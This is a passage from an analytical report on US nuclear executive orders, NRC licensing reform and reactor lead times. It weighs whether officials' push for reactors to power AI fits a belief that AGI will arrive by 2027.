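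The Army's reactor is due by September 30, 2028. Under the order, the Army regulates that reactor itself, so the NRC's timetable does not affect it. Antares looks closest to supplying the reactor. Antares (2026) promised criticality in 2026, electricity in 2027 and power for the military in 2028, and the company has met the first target. The other two are harder, and both depend on a reactor that does not yet exist.

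None of this gives a company the right to sell electricity to an ordinary data center, because by law the Department cannot license commercial reactors. Several companies expected to start filing with the NRC in late 2026. In the best case, one of them would submit a complete application at the end of the year and the NRC would approve it within 18 months, in mid-2028. If the company then built as quickly as Aalo built its test reactor, it could start selling power in early 2029. As of July, Deployable had sent the NRC only a letter of intent, a plan for working with the regulator and some technical papers. Valar was also at an early stage. On July 1 it announced a collaboration with the chipmaker Nvidia to explore data centers in Utah, according to KSL's *New partnership touts nuclear-powered AI with minimal water use* (2026).

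Even 2029 would be several years earlier than the schedules for larger plants. The reactors would supply very little power at first, but the pilots have made that date conceivable, which it was not in May 2025.

### The rewrite of the licensing rules

The NRC missed its November 23, 2026 deadline to finish rewriting its rules. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would go on "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC issued some final rules before the deadline, but the largest ones still seem to be proposals.

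| Rule | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Use of Energy and War Department tests | Final, October 22 |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Final, October 30 |
| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee | Direct final rule announced November 12, open to comment until December 17 |
| Separate licensing path for microreactors | Proposed, May |
| Security requirements | Proposed, June |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed, July |
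| Overhaul of licensing and oversight | Proposed, September |

The October 22 rule connects the pilots to commercial licensing. It was the NRC's first completed major change to reactor regulations under Order 14300, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) from Newsroom America, which carries the agency's announcements. A company with a new type of reactor must normally prove to the NRC that its safety features work. Under the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, it may now cite an earlier authorization by the Energy Department or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The company must explain which NRC requirements the earlier evidence meets and account for any changes since then, such as to the design, site or hazards.

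The final rule is more cautious than what Trump asked for. Order 14300 called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those the other departments had already considered, but under the rule the NRC still judges safety for itself. On the day of the deadline, the NRC also issued guidance on how to use the new route. The guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

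So far the companies can cite only their physics data and the Department's review of their safety analysis. A zero-power test provides no evidence about cooling at full power, which is what a regulator will most want to know about. The route should save more time once a pilot has run at power for a while.

The hearing rule deals with the delay that comes when a member of the public or a state formally challenges an application and a panel hears the dispute, which has often taken years. Hearings used to wait for the NRC staff to finish their technical review, but they will now start as soon as the panel accepts a challenge and run alongside the review. The NRC expects most cases to take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put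 a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investor newsletter, puts the evidence stage at about four months, down from nine or more. The rule helps only projects that somebody challenges, and only when the chance to request a hearing opens after the rule takes effect.

The November rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress created to advise the NRC. The committee will now concentrate on new types of reactor and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This should help companies that want to repeat an approved design, but probably not the first reactor of a new type, which the committee will still review.

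The September proposal goes much further. According to Newsroom America, the NRC wants to cut requirements it considers outdated and give both existing plants and new applicants more freedom in how they meet the rest. In July it had proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules. Patel (2026) wrote in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the rewrite might be the agency's most consequential in a generation. Companies cannot rely on either proposal until the NRC publishes final versions.

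### How much time a faster license saves

Licensing had begun to speed up before Trump signed the orders. Vogtle's review took four years. Kairos Power applied for permits to build Hermes 2 in July 2023 and got them about 16 months later, in November 2024, helped by the NRC's recent approval of a very similar Kairos reactor for the same site. TerraPower applied for its Wyoming permit in March 2024 and officially began construction in April 2026, so its review took about two years at most. The NRC can review both companies' applications for operating licenses while they build.

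Nieh told Reuters that the agency was getting closer to 18 months. The new rules should make that pace easier to keep for companies whose designs are not nearly identical to one already approved. The time saved by a shorter hearing and a narrower committee review should not be subtracted from the 18 months, because those changes are ways of meeting that limit.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its schedule the NRC takes up. The table uses the typical AP1000 schedule and the schedule of TerraPower's Wyoming plant, counted from the grant application.

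| | Without the reform | With an 18-month decision | With an instant license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AP1000 | 13 years | 10.5 years | 9 years |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 11 years | 10.5 years | 9 years |

For the AP1000, the 18-month limit cuts the wait by 2.5 years, or about a fifth. Construction takes up 9 of the remaining 10.5 years. The limit would have saved TerraPower about six months. The company spent most of the time before construction on design, fuel, financing and preparing its application, and none of the new deadlines apply to that work. Abolishing the license would still leave a wait of nine years in both cases.

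Changing what the NRC requires during construction could save more time than the deadlines do. If the September overhaul makes license amendments like Vogtle's rarer or simpler, it might shorten construction as well as licensing. Nobody can measure that until a company builds a plant under the new rules. Those savings would also require relaxing requirements, which critics see as dangerous.

### The safety dispute

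AI companies want gigawatts of power within a few years, but reactors often take 10 to 20, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry. Since nobody can build plants that fast, the report argues, the pressure falls on safety regulation, where governments can at least appear to save time.

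Their most specific complaint concerns radiation. Regulators have long used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The model underlies the principle that plants should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already under the legal limit. Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider both. Trump argued that they lack a sound scientific basis and can force plants to guard against doses smaller than people receive from nature. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that nobody has a well-tested replacement. They add that how much risk the public should bear is partly a political judgment, and that a supposed race to build AI is a poor reason to change it. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed changing one of its radiation rules.

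They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, which Microsoft and the Idaho laboratory have promoted as a way to save time. One reason is that a small mistake in such a document can have serious consequences. That worry should shrink as models improve, and engineers are supposed to check the drafts. Their other reason is harder to answer, because engineers write a safety case partly to understand the plant, and they may understand it less well if a model does the writing.

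The regulator's independence is also disputed. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman, who protested that firing him without cause went against the law and long practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must send its rules to the White House for approval. When Murphy asked about this, Nieh rejected it, saying that the NRC follows general administration policy, as other executive agencies do, and makes its own regulatory decisions.

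The industry defends the pilots by arguing that they make new reactors safer. Kincer and Houghtalen argue that developers used to go straight from a design to a commercial plant, taking on the technical, regulatory and financial risks all at once. Under the new programs, a company can find its mistakes in a small test reactor first. That is a good answer to the charge that untried designs are going to market too quickly, but it does not settle what the NRC should require of the commercial plants that follow.

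The objection is stronger against some of the rules than others. The hearing rule does not change the safety standards, although opponents may now have to argue their case before the NRC staff have finished their analysis. The October rule keeps the NRC's own review. The advisory committee rule removes a check in some cases. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) counts 85 license renewals, all for old plants, for which the rule ends mandatory committee review. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The critics' case is strongest against the proposals on radiation and environmental review, which would change what the NRC requires.

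The urgency of AI is a weak argument for accepting more risk, because even with an 18-month license a typical AP1000 would start operating too late to meet the demand that AI companies describe. Lower cost is a better argument for faster licensing, since a shorter and more predictable review reduces interest on borrowed money and makes lenders more willing to finance reactors.

Nieh has said that the NRC "will not issue a decision if it's not safe" and will take more time when it needs to. Order 14300 allows the clock to stop only when the applicant is at fault. These positions have not yet conflicted in public, but they will the first time a difficult application reaches its eighteenth month with a safety question still open.

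## Why does power in the 2030s seem to conflict with belief in AGI by 2027?

Even if the licensing reform works and the pilot companies keep their dates, most of the new electricity will arrive in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 seems to have little reason to want it. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone, perhaps a senior official or the head of an AI company, expects AGI by about 2027.
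2. That person also expects the contest over AI, usually with China, to be settled then or soon afterwards.
3. New reactors will deliver almost no electricity before the 2030s.
4. New reactors therefore cannot help win the contest.
5. So if the person pushes for new reactors in order to win, he or she does not really expect AGI by 2027, or has other aims, or has made a mistake.

Hardly anyone seems to have published the full argument. Instead, three claims circulate that people often treat as one: that nuclear power comes too late for data centers in general, that it fits badly with short timelines, and that the nuclear policy shows officials do not believe in short timelines.

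### Too late for data centers

Many analysts say that new reactors will come too late for data centers, an argument that doesn't depend on any view about AGI. In *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* (2026), John Pendleton, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on lead times, contrasts a data center that needs power in three years with a small reactor that takes a decade or more, and expects gas and renewables to fill the gap. The AI Now Institute's *New Work on AI Energy Infrastructure and Regulatory Safety* also describes nuclear timelines as "out of step with the pace of AI deployment."

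*The first US atomic rush was a bust* (Shrager, 2025) reports harsher views from critics interviewed two months after Trump signed the orders. Tim Judson, who runs the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, said the deals are for plants that may open in the 2030s, while companies are building the data centers today. Mycle Schneider, the main contributor to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, doubted that any SMR would be operating in the Western world ten years later. That may be too pessimistic, since Canada has already approved four at Darlington, Ontario, though at a cost of about US$15 billion.

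Supporters of nuclear power mostly agree about the order in which power sources can come online. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors faster building, told Shrager that the United States needed 90 GW for AI within five years. Fist would start with solar, batteries and gas, add large-scale geothermal a couple of years later, and then bring in small reactors. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* also puts gas first, with nuclear and more solar becoming important after 2030. *Tech Companies, Nuclear Power, and the Problem of Strategic Timing* (Calic and Wu 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes a coordination problem whose challenges include predicting when the market will be ready for nuclear energy and making deadlines clear to energy suppliers.

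Waiting for power is expensive because chips lose value even when idle. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, becomes obsolete in five years and draws 2 kilowatts including cooling. It loses $6,000 in value every year whether or not it runs. A year of electricity for it costs about $1,750 at $100 per megawatt-hour, and even at three times that price, the electricity costs less than the chip's yearly loss in value. A company with chips like these will pay a lot to get power early. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares off-grid supplies across the continental United States and concludes that getting power quickly matters more than what the energy costs.

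This timing is a good reason not to rely on new reactors for the data centers of 2027, but a much weaker reason not to build them, because companies will also open data centers in 2033. Pendleton's own midpoint of independent forecasts has US data centers using more than 550 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, while all the nuclear deals that technology companies have announced would supply just over 100, so the power would have buyers. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) treats speed-to-power as the central principle, but still warns that a shortage now must not distract policymakers from the long term, since "five years from now is tomorrow in the power sector." Lateness is an objection to building reactors at all only for someone who thinks the 2030s will not matter, perhaps because they expect AGI first.

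### Too late for AGI

Very few people have compared reactor dates with an AGI date in print. The clearest case is *How to get real about fueling the AI arms race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, apparently from 2025, by Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University and Chris Barnard of the American Conservation Coalition. They wrote that gas turbines had a three-year waiting list and the first small reactors would not come until the 2030s, while many companies expected AGI during Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. "Those timelines simply won't do," they concluded.

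The objection applies to gas as well as nuclear power. A gas turbine ordered in 2025 with a three-year wait arrives in 2028, too late for AGI in 2027. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is sold out beyond 2030. Anyone who concludes from a reactor order that the buyer doesn't believe in short timelines should conclude the same from many gas plant orders, though very few people do.

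Krejsa and Barnard also wanted the government to keep supporting nuclear power. They asked Congress to protect the tax credits for new reactors and the administration to streamline nuclear construction. Their preferred quick fix was to copy Texas, where developers can build solar plants and batteries with little delay. They added that none of this required believing all of Silicon Valley's promises.

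A blunter version of the argument was circulating online among people who follow AI by 2024. It holds that the reactors make no difference, because either AGI arrives before they do or AI doesn't grow enough to need them. This leaves out the middle case, in which AI keeps improving and companies keep building data centers for a decade without anyone reaching AGI. The forecasts of demand for 2035 describe roughly that case, and dismissing it requires being very sure that AI will either reach AGI soon or disappoint.

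### Too late to be sincere

The remaining claim is that the orders show the government does not expect AGI by 2027, because if it did, it would not spend its effort on reactors for the 2030s. This is an obvious suspicion, but published defenses of it are hard to find.

Most published inferences go the other way, treating US policy as evidence that officials do believe in AGI. Two months before Trump signed the orders, Salvaggio (2025) asked in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* why policymakers were acting as if AGI were close. An essay on the website of Vandenbroeck and co-workers concedes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 may not mention AGI explicitly, but cites its expansion of infrastructure as a sign of a fixation on AGI. Someone else could take the reactors in the same building program as a sign that officials do not believe in AGI, but construction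 plans cannot support either conclusion.

### The official must also believe the lead times

Step 3 is the best supported part of the argument. Luongo (2026), in *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future*, found it impressive that four companies reached criticality by July 4 but judged their reactors to be years from deployment. Even projects at existing plants may not add power until the 2030s. In October 2026 Amazon agreed to buy 690 MW from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, but only 190 MW of that is new capacity, which should arrive between 2030 and 2032 (nuclear-news, *AI's real bottleneck is electricity. Who will pay for it?*, 2026). The main exceptions are the restarts at Palisades and Crane, so a small part of the nuclear push does fit a short timeline.

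But step 5 is about what an official believes, so it holds only if the official knows that reactors are slow to build. An official who mistakenly thinks companies will be turning out small reactors by 2028 can expect AGI in 2027 and want reactors for it without contradiction.

Order 14299 sets a goal of an operating reactor within 30 months. People who set such a goal may be applying pressure, or they may be optimistic about how fast reactors can be built. That optimism would not indicate when they expect AGI.

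### The contest may not end with AGI

Someone can be certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 and still think the contest will last for decades, so step 2 needs its own argument.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, the leading developers pull away within months, and a rival who is a little behind has no time to catch up. If that happens, a reactor that opens in 2033 would come too late to affect who wins, though it could still matter if the winner needs vast amounts of electricity afterwards.

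The administration's stated strategy is quite different. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) summarizes the plan as saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and benefit from them "for decades to come." The ecosystem includes energy, data centers and applications as well as models. In that contest, AGI is one event along the way, and a country that has built more power plants by 2035 is better placed whatever happened in 2027. A 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also emphasizes what happens after the technology is developed. It objects that, amid the talk of imminent AGI, the country lacks a careful strategy for deploying and adopting AI.

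Talk of a race hides this difference, and it's not always clear that people who use the word have considered when the race ends. The Washington Examiner's *Small Modular Reactors are Gatorade for the AI race* calls the contest with China "existential" but proposes a kind of reactor that no American company has yet run commercially. This looks absurd if the race ends in 2027, but reasonable if the race is like the Cold War, which had no set end date. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise presents abundant electricity as necessary for everything the country hopes to do with AI.

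Step 2 is therefore the weakest of the premises about the world. The argument applies fully only to people who expect AI to take over AI research quickly and whoever gets there first to keep a lasting lead. Some people at AI companies and in forecasting groups expect this, but they are a much smaller group than those who say AGI is close.

### A reactor can help before it runs

Step 4 also assumes that the reactor cannot help if it produces no power in time, but a promise of nuclear power can be useful years before any electricity arrives.

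Oklo has agreements to supply 12 GW to Switch, a data-center company. Judson told Shrager that Oklo plans to start with gas generators and change to nuclear power if its reactors are ever approved and built, so the data center would not have to wait for the reactors. Pendleton suspects something similar of the large technology companies, whose nuclear deals let them benefit from nuclear power's climate-friendly reputation in the meantime. That reputation might be useful to a company that expects AGI in 2027 and meets local opposition to a gas-powered data center in 2026.

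Langabeer and Ramana (2026), in *Data centers powered by next-gen nuclear?*, go further and call the deals public relations. They point out that Amazon could decline to buy any electricity from its planned small reactors if the price is too high, and that Google and Kairos did not disclose the terms of their power purchase. Both are long-standing sceptics of nuclear power, but their point about the terms is fair regardless. If a company can walk away from a deal, signing it is poor evidence of what the company expects in 2033, and equally poor evidence that it has stopped expecting AGI by 2027.

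Part of Order 14299 could also work quickly, because the Energy Department can begin designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities without waiting for a reactor.

### What one order can show about a belief

The conclusion in step 5 includes three explanations, and people tend to assume the official is insincere. How well the evidence supports that explanation depends on how strongly the official believes AGI will arrive by 2027.

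Suppose the official who must decide whether to sign the orders is one of three people, who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 5 percent, 40 percent and 95 percent. Suppose also that steps 2 to 4 are correct, so the reactors are worthless if AGI arrives by then and useful if it does not. Each official's chance of signing equals the chance he or she gives to the reactors being useful. An observer who doesn't know which official is in office gives each a one-in-three chance, then learns that the official signed.

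| Official's chance of AGI by end of 2027 | Chance of signing | Observer's estimate before | Observer's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 33 percent | 59 percent |
| 40 percent | 60 percent | 33 percent | 38 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent | 3 percent |

The signature almost rules out the official who was 95 percent sure, and it slightly raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the signer is the 40 percent official. The sceptic is about 1.6 times as likely to have signed as the 40 percent official, a difference small enough that one remark in a speech could reverse the comparison.

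Most of the people associated with the 2027 date put the probability of AGI by then much nearer to 40 percent than to 95. Even Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of AGI before 2028 below 50 percent when the scenario came out. An official who fully agreed with the forecasts behind the scenario could therefore have signed all four orders the next month without contradiction.

The table also treats AI as the only reason to sign, which favors the argument. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that another reason, such as jobs, exports, power for Army bases or a liking for nuclear energy, would have been enough by itself. Then the three officials sign with probabilities of 98, 84 and 62 percent, and the observer's estimate for the most convinced one falls only from 33 to 25 percent. The orders give work to the Energy Department, the Army and the NRC, whose aims differ, and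 Shrager quotes a White House fact sheet that promises supremacy in both AI and nuclear power. Because the motives are so mixed, a signature is very weak evidence about an official's beliefs, even when that official is convinced AGI is near.

These numbers are invented, and a critic could reasonably lower the 60 percent for orders that mention AI so often. One real case is evidence against lowering it. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's 2027 AGI prediction and the energy bottleneck to post-industrial civilization* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei predicted systems of Nobel Prize level for late 2026 or early 2027, which is close to the confident belief in the bottom row of the table. Yet in July 2025 his company, Anthropic, asked the government to speed up permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power.

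Anthropic made the request among its proposals for AI infrastructure across the whole country. Under a separate heading on large-scale AI training, it asked for things that could help sooner, such as federal land for data centers and faster grid connections. So a company with one of the shortest timelines in the industry wanted both quick power for training and reactors that are easier to build. A critic could answer that Anthropic doesn't believe its chief executive's forecast either, but without separate evidence, the critic would be assuming the conclusion to explain away a counterexample.

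The apparent conflict comes from looking at one policy in isolation. Power the Future (2025), an energy advocacy group that explicitly wanted the United States to win "the race to AGI," called for natural gas to lead in the near term, alongside every other kind of steady generation. In such a program, nuclear power is one item among several and arrives late. A better test of an official's timeline is what the government does about power that can arrive within two years, and whether anyone planned it around an AI date. By comparison, ChinaTalk's *Energy* describes an earlier executive order on AI data centers as a way to get gigawatt-scale sites built on the timelines that leading developers would need. The dates in the nuclear orders are a July 4 celebration, a 2030 construction target and a 2050 capacity goal, which do not look like dates that anyone worked out from a forecast of AGI.

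## Did the people behind the orders expect AGI by 2027?

Nobody seems to have based the orders' dates on an AGI forecast, but the officials behind them could still have expected AGI by 2027. The best evidence is the reasons Trump gave in the orders and what his officials said about AI before and after he signed them.

### The reasons in the orders

The Federal Register printed all four orders on May 29, 2025, and none of them mentions AGI. They refer to AI or data centers only seven times in total, four of them in Order 14299.

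| Order | How AI comes in | Other reasons Trump gives |
|---|---|---|
| 14299, reactors on federal sites | Powering AI data centers, among other national-security uses | Military bases, exports, less reliance on foreign fuel |
| 14300, NRC reform | An example of an energy-intensive industry, with quantum computing | Independence from rival countries, blackouts, jobs |
| 14301, reactor tests | Data centers, first in a list of six uses | The energy emergency of January 2025, a lost lead in reactor building |
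| 14302, industrial base | "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" | Energy independence, uranium supply, a shortage of skills |

In Order 14302 Trump comes closest to the language of people who expect AGI soon. But the AI race is one of three challenges in the opening section, alongside energy independence and uninterrupted power for national security. The rest of the order deals with uranium, spent fuel, loans and apprenticeships, and does not mention AI. Someone with no interest in AI could also complain, as Trump does, that the United States took nearly 40 years to add as much nuclear capacity as another country added in 10, and that 87 percent of the reactors installed since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries.

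AI has a similar place in Order 14300. Trump also mentions the blackouts that had hit Spain and Portugal a month earlier and promises tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. The list in Order 14301 starts with data centers and continues with microchip factories, petrochemicals, healthcare, desalination and hydrogen.

AI matters much more in Order 14299, where Trump argues that AI computing at military sites and national laboratories needs power that neither an enemy nor a grid failure can cut off. His argument is about reliability, but someone racing to build AGI by 2027 would worry first about how soon the power arrives. Protection from grid failures is most valuable at a site that will run for decades.

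Even in that order, the longest section is about exports and does not mention AI. It directs the State Department to pursue at least 20 new nuclear trade agreements by the end of the 120th Congress in January 2029. American companies cannot sell nuclear technology to a country without such an agreement. Kaufman counted 25 existing agreements, covering 49 countries, and noted that Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey were all building their first nuclear plants with Russia.

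Dependence on Russia and China for nuclear fuel was another worry. The law firm Pillsbury identified it as the reason Trump turned to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents special powers over industry. The White House's fact sheet on Order 14299, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, mentions AI repeatedly but also expresses hope that exports will keep adversaries from controlling the industry. By contrast, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) opens with three purposes for Order 14300: less dependence on foreign technology, fewer regulatory barriers and support for the domestic nuclear industry.

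Officials gave the same mixture of reasons on the day of the signing, in statements collected in the Department of Energy's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders to Usher in a Nuclear Renaissance* (2025). Energy Secretary Wright said AI and Trump's manufacturing policies made it the perfect time for nuclear energy. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum talked about homes, factories and a stronger grid. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named energy independence and "continued dominance in AI and other emerging technologies".

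The next day, in a Fox News opinion piece titled *Trump Unleashes US Nuclear Renaissance with Bold Executive Orders*, Kratsios (2025) explained all four orders without mentioning AI. He may have left it out because it is easier to win public support with reliable, affordable electricity, but he evidently thought the case for the orders was good enough without AI.

### Believing in a race and believing in a date

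Trump's officials have talked constantly about an AI race with China, and much less about when AGI might arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both want to beat China, so talk of a race is little evidence of when an official expects AGI. A forecast, or a remark about how long the race will last, would be stronger evidence.

At the signing, Burgum spoke of the "AI arms race with China" and said that what the country did about electricity in the next five years would determine the next 50 (Daly and McDermott 2025, *Trump signs executive orders to speed development of U.S. nuclear power*, Associated Press). Five years from the signing is 2030, the deadline for having ten large reactors under construction, and 50 years is roughly the working life of a reactor. Someone who expected AI to settle the contest in 2027 would be unlikely to talk this way. However,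 Burgum may have been thinking only of the electricity industry, in which case the remark isn't evidence about when he expected AGI.

Wright came closer to a short timeline. On February 28, 2025, three months before the orders, he visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and announced plans to develop nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI, according to WUOT (2025). He said that AI was reaching critical mass and would change the world "in the next several years". In his official statement that day, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, he described the country as at the start of a new Manhattan Project. In July he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

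Wright gave no year in these remarks. The comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests a short, urgent effort with a definite end, since that project tested a bomb about three years after it began. But "several years" could mean 2028 or 2032, and a technology can change the world without being AGI. Wright also knew by August 2025, if not earlier, that reactors are slow to build, since he had doubts by then about the July 2026 goal for test reactors.

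Vice President J.D. Vance had come across the case for short timelines. Two days before the signing, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with him, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat 2025). Vance said he was worried about AI and had read the work of Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who had been a guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

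This is the clearest sign that a forecast of AGI by about 2027 had reached the top of the administration before Trump signed the orders. Vance took it seriously enough to discuss a pause, but he didn't endorse the date. In the same interview, he said that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, citing cash machines and bank tellers. Somebody who expected AGI within two years probably wouldn't choose that example. When the administration launched its AI Action Plan in July, Vance said the country could not take its edge for granted, according to Fortune (2025).

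David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the forecast. In a long post on X on August 9, 2025, he wrote that the "doomers", people who fear catastrophe from AI, had been wrong. According to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, Sacks said they had assumed that one leading model would rapidly improve itself into AGI and leave every competitor behind. Sacks instead saw several companies' models performing about equally well and overtaking each other with each release. He wrote that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

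Sacks still believed that the US was in an AI race. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reproduces much of his post, in which he says twice that competition among American companies "helps America win the AI race". He saw the race as a continuing contest between companies and countries, and did not expect it to end with a single superintelligence capturing all the value. In January 2026, he warned that public pessimism could cost the country its lead, according to Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026).

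The post is imperfect evidence about the orders. Sacks wrote it eleven weeks after the signing, he was arguing with people who wanted to regulate AI more tightly, and he admitted that the situation could change. He also worked on AI policy at the White House, while the officials who spoke for the nuclear orders were mostly responsible for energy, science and defense. But his statement is about AGI, which makes it more informative than speeches about beating China.

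### The Action Plan and the words of 2026

According to Fortune, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan produced the Action Plan. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. The plan may not mention AGI explicitly.

Krishnan described the plan's three aims in September 2025, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. The United States should be able to build the data centers and energy supply that AI needs, its companies should have the resources to make the leading models, and the world should use American AI instead of Chinese models or chips. The last aim is about market share, which has no fixed endpoint. At a conference in 2026, Krishnan said, again without giving a date, that the administration wanted to ensure the country had the energy to win the race and would do so by making permits easier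 to get.

By July 2026 Trump was celebrating companies that had met the deadline for test reactors. *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit deadline for new reactors* (Patteson, 2026) presents nuclear power as something both parties now want because AI needs so much electricity. Growing demand for electricity is a different reason to want nuclear power than the arrival of AGI.

Two months later, on September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the order uses it as a new name for all AI and leaves the legal definition unchanged. An official who says after that date that reactors will power Super Intelligence may therefore mean ordinary chatbots, whereas the same statement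 in May 2025 would have been good evidence of what the speaker expected.

None of Wright, Burgum, Kratsios, Vance, Sacks or Krishnan tied a reactor to a date for AGI in these remarks. Somebody in the administration may have done so elsewhere in a year and a half of speeches, hearings and interviews. One such remark would show what that person believed, but it would be little evidence of why Trump signed the orders in May 2025.

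### What Biden had already planned

The 2050 target comes more from climate policy than from AI. In December 2023, at the United Nations climate conference in Dubai, the United States joined more than 20 other countries in pledging to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In November 2024 the Biden administration set its own target of adding 200 GW to a US fleet of about 100 GW, which would also triple it. Trump kept the 2050 date but raised the total from 300 GW to 400 GW, so two-thirds of the increase in his order was already official policy. At the signing he called reactors safe and clean but, as Daly and McDermott noted, did not mention the climate.

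Much of the licensing reform also came from the 2024 law, passed before his term. Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, made this point after reviewing drafts of the orders (Behr 2025, *Trump orders dramatic speedup of US nuclear development*). Developers of small reactors already had support from both parties and money from Biden's Energy Department.

The plan to put reactors for AI on federal land also slightly predates Trump's orders. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, archived in full as AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers able to train the most advanced models. Trump has since rescinded it, but its dates are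 still useful for comparison.

| | Biden, November 2024 and January 2025 | Trump, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear capacity by 2050 | 200 GW | 300 GW |
| AI data centers on federal land | Construction starts by January 1, 2026, with full operation by December 31, 2027 | No date |
| Reactors to serve AI | Up to ten sites that could supply data centers by December 31, 2035 | One reactor at the first Energy Department site by November 23, 2027 |

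Biden's order set separate schedules for data centers and nuclear reactors. The data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027, and their owners had to buy enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour from the start. The Interior Department was to look for sites where power plants could be running by the end of 2027 or soon afterwards, with a preference for land already open to solar projects, and to mark out at least five zones for geothermal energy. Reactors had another eight years. The order's drafters evidently knew about nuclear lead times and didn't make the first data centers wait for nuclear power.

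The order gives no reason for choosing 2027. It calls for building fast enough to stay ahead of competitors, which is again an argument about a race. The date fits a forecast of AGI in the next few years, but three years is also a normal time to find a site and build a large data center.

Trump's date for the first reactor is 30 months after he signed the order. It falls 38 days before the date on which Biden wanted the data centers fully running, but this seems to be a coincidence rather than a sign of a common deadline taken from AI forecasts. The other nuclear dates have similarly ordinary origins. July 4, 2026 was the country's 250th birthday, and September 30, 2028 is the last day of the government's fiscal year.

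CSIS analysts traced the link between federal land and AI back to Biden's order and saw this as a sign that both parties now want the government to lead in the global competition over AI. The main addition in Trump's order was the early reactor. Biden had asked only for a list of suitable sites within 180 days and a plan within a year.

### An adviser who did expect AGI soon

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI under Biden, had the clearest short timeline of the officials who worked on AI policy. In March 2025, after leaving the White House, he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that he expected systems that would fit the term AGI within the next couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president (Klein 2025, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*). He said Biden's team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after its time in office.

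The interview's title is stronger than the evidence in it, because Buchanan was one former adviser and others in the administration may have disagreed with him. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article about the interview in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes him more loosely as expecting transformative AI before the end of the decade. On either version of his view, AGI would come well before 2035.

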